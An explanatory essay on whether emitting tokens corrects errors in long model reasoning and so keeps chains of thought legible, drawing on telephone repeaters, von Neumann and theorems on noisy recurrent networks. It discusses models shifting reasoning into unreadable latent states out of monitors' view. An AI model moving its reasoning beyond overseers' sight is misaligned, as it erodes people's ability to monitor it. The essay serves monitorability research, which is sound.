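# Discretization as error correction, and whether it keeps long AI reasoning readable

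## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. Before answering a hard question, current models work through it in a long passage of tokens that people can read. AI safety researchers value this text highly because it gives some view of how a model decides what to do. They disagree about whether models will keep reasoning this way. Many expect future models to reason in raw numbers instead, which can hold far more information. The opposing argument, borrowed from digital engineering, is that writing a token rounds off the small errors in a model's computation, and that long reasoning without such rounding would drift into nonsense.

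### From numbers to tokens

The model keeps a table with one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up the vectors for the text so far and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The vector that the model holds at a given layer and position is a hidden state. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it ends with a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

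$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. It adds that token to the text, looks up its vector and begins the next forward pass. The forum post *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* gives this loop in one line of code, in which the next input is the vector for a token sampled from the last output.

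Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 5 and 3. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 88 and 12 percent. If a small error in the computation changed the scores to 4.8 and 3.1, the first token would still lead. A program that always picks the most likely token would then feed the same vector into the next pass as it would have without the error. The gap between the two scores is the decision margin, and noise has to exceed it to change the choice. Random sampling complicates this, because it picks the second token about one time in eight even without an error.

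Besides the token, the model carries information from one pass to the next in a KV cache, which stores results from earlier positions for later positions to read through attention. But each layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that layer. The top layers' results return to the bottom of the stack only as a token. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, concluded that unreadable thinking can already span a whole trace but has to stay shallow.

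The text that a model writes for itself before it answers is its chain of thought, or trace. It lets the model carry a calculation further than one stack of layers would allow. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning carried in hidden states instead of written tokens, and commentators also call it neuralese. Researchers have three main ways of carrying state without words:

- With continuous thoughts, the model takes its last hidden state as the next input, in place of a token's vector.
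- A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token.
- Latent feedback keeps the written token and adds the last hidden state to it as part of the next input.

The best-known system with continuous thoughts is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* in December 2024. They started from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They removed the step that turns the final hidden state into a token and fed the state directly back in as input (Quanta Magazine, 2025). *Reflections on Neuralese*, another forum post, reports that this saved between two thirds and nine tenths of the reasoning tokens, with roughly the same performance. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and is tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about what the largest models would gain.

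### Seventeen bits

The case for latent reasoning usually starts by comparing how much information a token and a hidden state can carry. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, about the size of a single number at the precision models commonly use. AI 2027, a forecasting scenario that *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes, compares this with the thousands of such numbers in a hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as many as the token.

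Described that way, the design looks absurd, and proponents of neuralese have illustrated this vividly. The same scenario, in a passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* adds that many of the tokens are glue words such as "the" and "is", each of which requires a full forward pass.

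Zhu, Hao and colleagues, in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with only two layers can use continuous steps to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. It needs $D$ steps, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known method using discrete chains of thought in a transformer of fixed depth needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points. With 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that is ten steps against roughly a million. The continuous method can take fewer steps because a vector can hold many partial routes at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, make a similar case for continuous tokens that track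 several discrete traces in parallel. However, a better discrete method may exist, and searching a network suits parallel exploration unusually well.

The figure of four thousand also overstates the loss. It measures how much a hidden state could store, which may be far more than the next step needs, and it leaves out what the KV cache already carries forward. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers whether the vocabulary divides the space of hidden states into just the bins that matter, so that the model discards only superfluous information. But it argues that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors consisted of symbols for human speech sounds.

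### The argument from error correction

The error-correction argument accepts that discretization loses information but denies that this is a defect. Tomar (2025) gave an early version in *The Power of Discreteness (in Language Models)*, which argues that any real system predicting continuous values makes some error at its first step, even if only a small one, and has no way to keep that error from growing as later steps build on it. A discrete system sorts each prediction into a bin, so the error doesn't carry over to the next step. Tomar compares this with listening to speech. We match each sound to a word we know before going on to the next, and without that we would lose track of what was being said within seconds.

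Tomar also ran a small experiment on a model with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To imitate continuous input, Tomar gave tokens interchangeable duplicates and swapped them in at random, so the same context rarely appeared twice. The model got worse at predicting the next token as the number of duplicates grew. It did partly better when Tomar counted any duplicate of the right token as correct, but this improvement was bound to occur, because the pooled probability of several duplicates can never be lower than the probability of one of them. The experiment shows that needless variety in the input makes prediction harder. It is much weaker evidence about how errors accumulate, because Tomar measured the error of single steps and inferred from it what would happen over long runs.

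A fuller version of the argument circulates on AI safety forums. Every forward pass introduces some error, or noise, because the computation is finite, training leaves flaws, and the inputs differ from those seen in training. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the noise blends with the content, because nothing marks which part of the vector is a mistake. If the model uses that vector as its next input, the next pass carries the noise forward and adds more. After hundreds or thousands of passes, the state has drifted far from any correct line of reasoning, and there is no single place where it went wrong. Writing a token interrupts this buildup because the vocabulary serves as a codebook, like that of a digital telephone repeater, which identifies the symbol it has received and sends out a fresh copy.

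When noise exceeds the decision margin, rounding cannot remove it, and the model writes the wrong token. According to this argument, even that favours tokens, because the error occurs at a specific place in the trace. The model can reread the trace, check that token, and continue from the same point with a different one. This is what backtracking in a chain of thought looks like, and a continuous trajectory has no such branch points. But reasoning may not often fail at a single token. A trace can also go wrong over a run of tokens that are each reasonable in context.

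Engineers often store the KV cache at lower precision to save memory, and nobody expects this to improve the model's reasoning. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why rounding would not help everywhere, and they give two answers. First, engineers usually apply this compression after training, so the model never learned to exploit it. Second, noise in the cache does not build up from one token to the next, because every position starts from an exact token vector and a signal crosses at most one stack of layers before it reaches the top, whatever route it takes through attention.

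That seems right, but a single forward pass is already a long continuous computation, and it works. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, has 94 layers. It is unclear from the argument why ten such passes in a row would be ruinous when one is harmless, or where the threshold lies. One defender concedes that three passes without a token might still be mostly fine, but holds that letting the error grow through tens or hundreds of passes is not worth it. The dispute is then about how fast the error grows with each pass and whether training can slow it.

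*JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2025) starts from the same worry about compounding errors but arrives at the opposite design. It attributes these errors to tokens, because current models tie their reasoning to the sampling of words, and a badly chosen word becomes input for everything after it. The proposed system reasons purely in latent space and leaves the wording to a separate module, the Talker, so that a wording error should not affect the reasoning.

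### Six premises

Suppose that tokens do absorb noise. It takes several further steps to conclude that people will be able to follow what advanced models are doing. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Continuous states accumulate error. When a model feeds hidden states back into itself over many steps, small errors grow until they spoil the result.
2. Tokens remove that error, because choosing a symbol discards any deviation smaller than the decision margin.
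3. No other remedy is as good.
4. Capable models will therefore keep using tokens for long reasoning.
5. Those tokens will stay legible, meaning that a person or another model can understand the text.
6. Legible traces will be monitorable, meaning that a reader can predict relevant facts about the model's behaviour from them.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together about a 26 percent chance. The conclusion could still turn out to be true for other reasons, even if a premise is false.

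The claim that no other remedy is as good gets the least attention, though much of the argument depends on it. A network might learn to pull its own states back towards familiar values. It might also round hidden states to a learned codebook unrelated to words, or write a token only occasionally. Tomar accepts that discreteness keeps errors in check but calls the choice to discretize at every token arbitrary, and proposes letting the model decide when to commit to a word and when to pass on a continuous state. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* instead proposes decoding each vector into several tokens or even whole sentences, which would widen the channel while staying within language.

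Legibility needs a separate argument, because rounding works on any finite set of symbols, whatever they mean. One defender of tokens even proposes retraining models on a vocabulary of 500 to 1,000 symbols, so that they would have to develop their own language. Friedman (2026), in *"Thinkish" and "Neuralese" (with an aside about Llanito)*, quotes the writer Nicholas Andresen's distinction between Thinkish, which is compressed and odd but which a patient reader could in principle parse, and neuralese, which never takes the form of words. A model that writes only tokens could still drift into Thinkish, or into text that even a patient reader couldn't parse. Even a clear trace may not be enough for monitoring, because it may leave out the consideration that determined what the model did.

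### Who expects the text to go

TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* (2026) reports an "emerging consensus" in favour of reasoning in latent space. People who follow the question for safety reasons seem much more divided. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six arguments for expecting the change and seven against, and its author has no confident view.

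Error correction comes up only once in that collection, as a passing remark in a comparison with human thought. The stronger reasons for expecting text to survive concern training. A standard transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas a model that needs its previous hidden state to begin the next position has to process them in order. Models learn from written text, and no comparable stock of continuous thoughts exists. Researchers have also tried for decades to make recurrent networks stable, and according to the post, no neuralese model is known to work at scale. Any of these obstacles could keep models writing tokens even if noise were not a problem.

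On the other side, the post observes that companies now spend much more on the later stages of training, where working sequentially is less of a disadvantage. It also argues that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, since a model with hidden recurrence can do whatever a text-writing model does and use the recurrence as well. Noise does not refute this, because such a model could still write a token whenever it needed one. But this is about what a model could do in principle, and training may not produce a model that does it.

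Views on safety do not closely follow these forecasts. *Reflections on Neuralese* urges developers to keep neuralese out of the most advanced models, arguing that it would remove nearly all ability to interpret their reasoning. *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* welcomes it, because developers could then train a model through its entire chain of reasoning. The post concedes that the training signals, called gradients, tend to vanish or explode over long chains. This problem is closely related to the noise problem, because the sensitivities that multiply together as a gradient passes backwards through the steps also determine how much a small error grows going forwards. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* doubts that dropping language would gain much, since people have spent a long time making it complete and efficient, but still thinks that losing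 the chain of thought would make an alignment failure much more likely.

The post also cites a prediction market, set up by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, on whether early transformative AI systems will primarily use text. It stood at 47 percent at the time. Under Roger's definition, reasoning is text-based only if every path of more than 100,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, passes through a discrete format people can understand. A forward pass in Qwen3-235B takes about 470 such operations. Because the format must be understandable as well as discrete, someone certain that models would keep writing tokens could still reasonably have bet against text.

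## Why can digital systems run for long without accumulating noise?

A signal on a long telephone line weakens as it travels, so engineers place amplifiers, called repeaters, along the route. An analog repeater also amplifies the noise that the line has added so far, and the next stretch adds more. Digital transmission restricts the signal to a few standard values, such as a pulse or a gap. Each repeater detects which standard value the sender used and transmits a fresh pulse of exactly that size, a process called regeneration.

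*An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation System of Toll Quality*, a 1948 Bell Labs paper, says that a repeater can make received pulses "as good as new" as long as noise and distortion in each link stay below the fairly large threshold at which the repeater can no longer distinguish a pulse from a gap. The paper adds that no repeater can fully repair a signal that has no standard values. A received voltage of 0.83 might be a distorted 0.8 or 0.9, or the sender might have meant 0.83.

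### A hundred hops

Suppose a sender transmits either +1 or −1, and each hop between repeaters adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Analog repeaters restore the signal to its original strength but pass the noise along. The variances of independent noises add, so after $n$ hops the noise has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{n}$. After 100 hops that is 2, twice the size of the signal. The receiver then misreads the sign whenever the noise is larger than 1 and has the opposite sign to the signal, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

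Suppose each repeater instead reads the sign of the signal and sends out a fresh +1 or −1. A hop then causes an error only if the noise pushes the signal more than five standard deviations toward the opposite sign, and the probability $q$ of this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Over 100 hops, the total chance of error is about 3 in 100,000. Analog repeaters would need the noise in every hop to be about eight times smaller to do as well.

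Regeneration slows the decay of the message but does not end it. Since a second mistake cancels the first, the chance that the sign is wrong after $n$ hops is

$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1-2q)^n\right]$$

which creeps towards one half as the chain gets longer. The chain with regeneration does reach an error rate of 31 percent, but only after about 1.7 million hops.

This enormous advantage depends on noise staying well inside the margin. The same calculation with noisier hops gives:

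| Standard deviation of noise per hop | Wrong after 100 analog hops | Wrong after 100 hops with a decision at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 49.5% |

At 0.5, deciding at every hop is worse than deciding only at the end, because each decision discards the information about how close it was. A repeater that receives −0.05 sends out −1, just as it would if it had received −1.3, and no later repeater can recover the difference. The repeater therefore passes on an error larger than the margin as if it were a clean signal.

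The repeater also erases any intermediate values the sender intended. It turns 0.7 into 1 whether the missing 0.3 was noise or part of the message. Digital telephony works around this by measuring the voice at regular intervals, rounding each measurement to a fixed scale, and encoding the result as several on-off pulses, seven of which can distinguish 128 levels. The initial rounding permanently loses some detail, but it happens only once, and engineers can reduce the loss by using more pulses per measurement.

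### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Unlike the repeaters in this example, which never malfunction and only have to preserve a message, a computer has to transform its data at every step, and its parts sometimes fail. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how reliable a machine with such parts could be. He assumed that every component fails independently with the same small probability $\varepsilon$.

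One of von Neumann's examples is a memory loop that should keep firing once triggered. The chance that it is in the wrong state after a number of cycles follows the formula for the repeater chain, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $q$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the loop is in the right state about 68 percent of the time after 100 cycles. After 1,000 cycles, its state is effectively random. Von Neumann called this outcome irrelevance, because the machine still gives an answer but the answer no longer depends on the input.

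His remedy is to run three copies of the machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, at least two of the three are wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. The component that counts the votes can fail too, so the final output is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and each copy is wrong 5 percent of the time, one vote reduces the error to 1.7 percent, a second reduces it to 1.1 percent, and further rounds leave it just above 1 percent. Voting cannot push the error below $\varepsilon$, the failure rate of the last component, but it can stop the error from growing. This works only if $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth. At or above that rate, the voting components add errors faster than the votes remove them, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

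One sixth is the ceiling in the most favourable case, where a component only compares copies of one message. Components that compute combine different inputs, and the errors add up. With three inputs, the chance of a wrong output can be as high as $\varepsilon + 3\eta$. Von Neumann's rigorous construction alternates computing with voting and needs components that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. It also roughly triples the number of parts with each further step in the calculation. At 160 steps, the machine would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ parts, somewhat more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

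A more economical design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same message. The bundle means yes if at least 93 percent of its wires are active and no if at most 7 percent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The components that do the computing, which von Neumann called executive organs, also degrade the message. Two input bundles with 5 percent of their wires wrong can produce an output bundle with about 10 percent wrong. Restoring organs then reduce the errors by shuffling the wires, grouping them in threes and replacing each group with its majority value. If 80 percent of the wires are active, one such round raises the figure to about 90 percent and another to about 97.

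This version tolerates component failure rates up to 1.07 percent. For components that fail 0.5 percent of the time, von Neumann put the chance of a malfunction in one operation at about 3 percent with 1,000 wires per bundle, and at less than one in a billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical for the technology of the time, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

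The shuffling is necessary because all these figures depend on errors being independent. If a mistake keeps returning to the component that made it, the machine can preserve it as reliably as the correct message. If three copies share a design fault, they will all give the same wrong answer. Voting over several samples from one language model has a similar weakness.

Von Neumann also observed that stability alone does not preserve information. A device that returns to the same level whatever its input has no memory. To store one bit, it needs at least two levels it can return to, and it must return to the right one. The same applies to attempts to stabilize continuous reasoning. A network that pulled every hidden state to a single point would be stable, but it would erase the information those states carried.

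Later theorists kept the main elements of this account. Gács (1986) wrote that information stored anywhere during a computation decays unless the machine actively maintains it, and that reliable computing with unreliable parts requires massive parallelism. Evans (1994), in *Information Theory and Noisy Computation*, calculated how fast a signal loses information as it crosses a noisy channel, and used this to derive how deep a reliable circuit of noisy components must be.

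### The price of precision

Restoration is valuable, but *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) compared the resources that analog and digital computation need and concluded that the most efficient computation mixes the two and spreads the work over many wires. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) extended the comparison to living cells.

Analog machines need few parts because they use physical laws to do arithmetic. To add two numbers, an engineer can represent them as currents and join the wires. One analog wire can also carry many bits, while a digital machine needs a wire for each bit and has to compute the sum with logic gates. In a cell, two genes that produce the same protein already form an analog adder, whatever precision is needed. According to Sarpeshkar, a digital adder for $N$-bit numbers would need $17N - 7$ separate protein signals, or 129 for eight bits.

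But an analog signal needs far more resources as it gets more precise. The usual way to reduce random noise is to average over more electrons, more molecules or more time, and averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the amount. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise, which takes four times as much averaging. Going from 4 bits to 12 therefore takes about 65,000 times as much averaging in an analog signal, while the digital adder needs only about three times as many signals. Digital machines avoid this steep growth because they spread a precise number over many wires, none of which has to be precise itself.

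Sarpeshkar estimates that for addition in a yeast cell, analog computation uses less energy than digital below about 10 bits of precision and fewer molecules below about 8 bits. These crossover points depend heavily on assumptions. If a digital 1 took 2,000 protein molecules instead of 20,000, the energy crossover would fall to about 7 bits, and electronic circuits have their own crossovers. The general pattern, in which analog is more efficient at low precision and digital at high precision, is more certain than any of these numbers because it follows from how resource use grows with precision.

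Sarpeshkar's preferred design joins several analog units of moderate precision and uses digital signals to make decisions, restore values and communicate between units. An experimental chip adds 16-bit numbers this way, using four analog units, each precise to 4 bits. By the fourfold rule, a single analog signal with 16 bits of precision would need about 17 million times the resources of one with 4 bits.

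### How often to restore

A hybrid machine needs a rule for how much analog work to do before it cleans up the signal. Two costs pull in opposite directions here, and a simplified chain shows how they balance. Suppose that $n$ analog stages lie between one restoration and the next, and that the restoring device can cope with a total noise variance of $V$. Each stage may then add at most $V/n$. If a stage that spends resources $c$ adds noise of variance $k/c$, for some constant $k$, it has to spend $kn/V$ to stay within its share. The restoring device costs $R$, which the $n$ stages split between them. The total cost per stage is

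$$C(n) = \frac{kn}{V} + \frac{R}{n}$$

The first term rises with $n$, because a longer stretch requires quieter stages. The second falls, because more stages share each restoration. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{RV}{k}}$$

With $k/V = 1$ and $R = 100$, the best stretch between restorations is 10 stages long and requires 20 units per stage. Restoring after every stage, or only after every hundred, would require 101 units per stage. The best stretch is longer when restoration requires more units, and shorter when the stages are noisier or the standard values are closer together. In an ordinary digital chip, the gates that compute also restore the signal, so restoration happens at every step and requires almost nothing extra.

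Telephone engineers faced a version of this choice. *Hybrid Digital Transmission Systems Part I* (1968), another Bell Labs paper, considers pulses with several levels, for which digital repeaters may be too complicated and costly to install everywhere the signal needs amplifying. In that case it recommends placing several analog repeaters between the digital ones. The digital repeaters then usually need automatic equalization, extra circuitry that corrects distortion. So $R$ is not really constant, because a longer analog stretch can make the restoration at its end more expensive.

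### A forward pass as an analog stretch

A language model looks much like such a hybrid, with the forward pass as the analog stretch and the token as the restoration at its end. The comparison helps explain why one forward pass could be harmless even if ten in a row, without a token between them, would be ruinous. Beyond some length, further continuous computation may do more harm than good, even if there is no sharp threshold. But it would be a coincidence if the best length were exactly one forward pass, since developers choose the number of layers for other reasons. The hybrid argument doesn't rule out a best interval of half a pass or five passes.

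The formula does not apply directly to a language model, partly because restoration has different drawbacks there. Scoring the vocabulary takes some computation, but the greater drawback is probably the loss of information that the token leaves out. That loss is hard to quantify, especially since the KV cache preserves some of the information. The margin also varies. Telephone engineers choose the distance between their standard values, whereas a model may score one token far above the rest at one step and two tokens almost equally at the next.

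Each layer of a network can amplify or shrink the noise that reaches it, whereas each hop in the repeater chain passes on earlier noise at its original size. If every layer enlarged an error by 5 percent, the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B would make it about 98 times as large. If every layer shrank it by 5 percent, less than 1 percent of it would be left. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) showed that even arbitrarily small noise limits what continuous machines can compute in principle, but how soon noise causes trouble in practice depends largely on how much each layer amplifies or shrinks it.

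More fundamentally, "noise" means something different for language models. They run on digital chips, which already regenerate every bit of every hidden state, so the thermal fluctuations that determine how many resources precision requires in Sarpeshkar's comparison hardly matter. The error-correction argument is mostly about flaws in what the model has learned, which are not random. The same input tends to produce the same mistake, so neither averaging nor a vote among identical copies will remove it.

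A repeater also has a much easier task than a model, because it only has to recover a symbol that was already sent, and noise has usually changed the signal only slightly. A model has to work out the next token itself. If it has misunderstood the problem, it may score a wrong token far above the others, and the rounding step will then pass on the error instead of correcting it.

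## What can a machine with noisy continuous states compute?

In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out what recurrent neural networks can compute in principle. A recurrent network's state is a vector of continuous values, and the network calculates each new state from the previous one and the next input symbol. Like a model that reasons in latent space, it carries its state forward without rounding it to a word. With unlimited precision, a network of fixed size can do any computation that a digital computer can. Even a little noise removes much of this power, though the loss matters less in practice than in theory.

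### A counter in the digits of a number

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved that a network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' values and the input, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Since the number of units cannot grow, the unlimited memory has to fit into the digits of the units' values.

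The proof uses three counters, which are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The network stores a count of $s$ as the binary fraction 0.11…1 with $s$ ones, which equals $q = 1 - 2^{-s}$. The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The network adds one by computing $q/2 + 1/2$ and subtracts one by computing $2q - 1$. To check whether a counter is empty, it doubles $q$ and clips the result, which gives 0 for an empty counter and 1 for any other. The first version of the proof needed at most 100,000 units. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992) reduced this to about 1,000 and showed that the simulation takes time proportional to the Turing machine's running time.

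All of this depends on exact arithmetic. The gap between neighbouring counts halves with every addition, so 20 and 21 differ by only about one part in two million, and noise of one part in a million would make them indistinguishable. A longer computation may need more digits. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) showed that a network whose weights can have infinitely many digits is more powerful than a Turing machine. No physical device could have such weights, so the result is a good reason to be suspicious of exact continuous models.

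### Regular languages

In this theory a language is a set of strings, and a machine recognizes the language if it can determine which strings belong to it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives its next state for each current state and input symbol. The languages that finite automata can recognize are called regular. For example, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s is regular, because two states are enough to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The set of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s is not regular, because the machine would have to count the 0s, and their number has no limit. The counter in the digits of $q$ could count them.

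Maass and Orponen showed that arbitrarily small analog noise reduces such machines to the power of finite automata. Their result applies under these conditions:

- The state has a fixed number of dimensions and stays within a bounded region.
- Each step applies a fixed rule to the state and the input symbol, and adds random noise that is spread over a continuous range of values.
- For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, the machine accepts every string in the language with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ and every other string with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, however long the string is.

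Intuitively, a bounded region has room for only a limited number of states that remain distinguishable once noise has blurred them.

A digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, so this limit still allows a great deal of computation. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state could reliably store only one bit. The hidden state would still have $2^{4096}$ distinguishable settings and carry about 250 times as many bits as a token. The theorem therefore rules out storing unlimited memory in the digits of a number, but it allows a noisy latent channel much wider than text.

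### Gaussian noise and the last few symbols

How much of the automaton's power a noisy network keeps depends on whether the noise has a maximum size. Maass and Orponen also showed that noisy networks can recognize every regular language if the noise never exceeds some small bound. Gaussian noise has no such bound. Very large disturbances are rare but always possible.

Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, studied networks that follow the rule

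$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(Wx_t + b\,u_t + h + v_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the input symbol coded as a number, $W$, $b$ and $h$ are weights, and $v_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each value into a fixed range. They proved that such networks can recognize only definite languages, where the last $r$ symbols decide whether a string belongs, for some fixed $r$. (For strings shorter than $r$, a finite list specifies which ones belong.) "Ends with 0" is a definite language, but "begins with 0" and "has an even number of 1s" are not, since changing one early symbol changes the answer.

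So no network of this kind can reliably remember the first symbol of an arbitrarily long string, even though that symbol is a single bit. A larger network, better weights or letting the designer choose the noise parameters would not help. The same limit applies to any update rule on a bounded state space, and to any noise that can carry the state from anywhere into one fixed region with a probability density above some positive constant.

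The proof shows that, under these assumptions, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, at every step, the network behaves with probability at least $c$ as if it had drawn its new state from a distribution independent of its past. If two copies of the network with different histories read the same $r$ symbols, their chances of ending in an accepting state differ by at most $(1-c)^r$. Once this bound falls below $2\gamma$, the network can no longer accept one history and reject the other. If $c$ is 0.01 and the network has to be right three times out of four, this happens after 69 steps. If $c$ is one in a billion, it takes about 700 million steps.

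The theorem gives no reason to prefer tokens over continuous states, because Rabin (1963) had already proved the same limit for discrete machines in which every state has some chance of jumping to every other. A language model that samples its tokens and sees only a fixed window of its past text is much like these machines, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The theorems don't cover models whose memory grows with each step. These include models that keep everything they have written and models with continuous thoughts, which add each thought to the KV cache. Looped transformers fit the theorems' assumptions better because each loop replaces the previous loop's hidden states.

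Maass and Sontag also proved that noisy analog networks can imitate circuits of threshold gates if the networks are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through a fixed number of layers and never return. A threshold gate outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum is large enough. For any circuit of these gates, they could build a noisy network with the same number of gates that gives nearly the same output with any desired probability below 1. They multiplied all the weights by a large factor, which made the noise small by comparison and pushed the units close to their extreme values. This fits the observation that a single forward pass can be reliable despite its many layers. It also shows how a continuous network can do its own rounding, although training isn't guaranteed to find such weights.

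### How an error grows

The theorems give no indication of how quickly errors accumulate in an ordinary network. A simple model of this has two parts. Each step multiplies the existing error $e_t$ by a gain $L$, and it adds fresh, independent noise $w_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ (here a number, unrelated to the squeezing function above):

$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + w_t$$

Multiplying an error by $L$ multiplies its variance by $L^2$, and the variances of independent errors add. If the error starts at zero, its variance after $n$ steps is therefore

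$$V_n = \sigma^2\left(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(n-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{L^{2n}-1}{L^2-1}$$

When $L = 1$ the sum is simply $n\sigma^2$, as in the chain of analog repeaters. With a noise variance of 1 per step, 100 steps give:

| Gain per step | Variance of the error | Standard deviation | What is left of an initial difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
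| 1.05 | about 170,000 | about 410 | about 130 |

A gain of 0.9 limits the noise, and the variance levels off at 5.3 however long the network runs. But this gain also shrinks meaningful differences between states along with the errors. Two states that began 1 apart, perhaps because they represented different answers to an earlier step, end up 0.00003 apart, a difference far too small to detect through the noise. Von Neumann described this kind of stability without memory.

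At a gain of 1.05 the original difference is easier to detect than at a gain of 1, because noise that enters late has fewer steps to grow. This advantage doesn't last long, because a bounded state cannot keep expanding in every direction, and the simple formula stops applying once values reach their limits.

The table also assumes random noise, but a model's learned flaws may push the state in the same direction at every step. After 100 steps, a constant push of 1 adds up to 10 at a gain of 0.9, 100 at a gain of 1, and about 2,600 at a gain of 1.05. At a gain of 1, the total is ten times the typical random error, so continuous states may accumulate more error in language models than the standard noise calculation implies.

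### Several places to return to

A network's gain can vary between states, so it can shrink small errors around a few chosen states while keeping those states far apart. These states are called attractors because the system returns to them after a small disturbance.

For example, a single unit might have the next value $\tanh(2x)$, where $x$ is its current value and tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This unit has two attractors, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Close to either one, the gain is about 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of an error. At zero, halfway between them, the gain is 2, so nearby values move apart. A starting value of 0.7 becomes 0.89, then 0.94, then 0.96, while a starting value of −0.1 moves towards −0.96. After enough steps, the unit has kept the sign of its starting value and lost the rest, which is what a digital repeater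 does to a pulse.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network running a finite automaton must organize its state space to match the states of the smallest automaton that does the same computation. The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that if the computation is robust, each state of the automaton has its own region in the network's state space. The regions do not overlap, and each has some volume, so an error that leaves the network's state inside the correct region does not change the answer. Each input symbol must send every point in a region into the region for the automaton's next state. In a network that checks whether the number of 1s is even, the symbol 0 keeps points in their current region and the symbol 1 sends them to the other region.

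Casey also concluded that noisy finite-dimensional networks can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof of this corollary had a gap, which Casey repaired in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular* (1998).

Networks can learn such regions without a vocabulary. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), Manolios and Fanelli trained recurrent networks and tested them on strings much longer than those in training. They found that a measure of how tightly the states clustered correlated with stability, and that with long enough training the networks could become true finite automata. These were tiny networks learning simple rules, so the results don't show whether large language models form useful attractors.

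This result suggests that a bounded machine needs something like discrete states to compute reliably for a long time under noise, which supports one part of the error-correction argument. But these states can be regions of the machine's continuous state, and the regions need not correspond to words. This weakens the premise that no other remedy is as good as tokens. The mathematics does not establish that premise, so it needs evidence about what training produces.

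### How long a memory lasts

Under Gaussian noise, even a state held by attractors will eventually jump to the wrong attractor. But Maass and Sontag's theorem is about strings of unlimited length, and a model that reasons for 10,000 steps only needs a memory that lasts that long.

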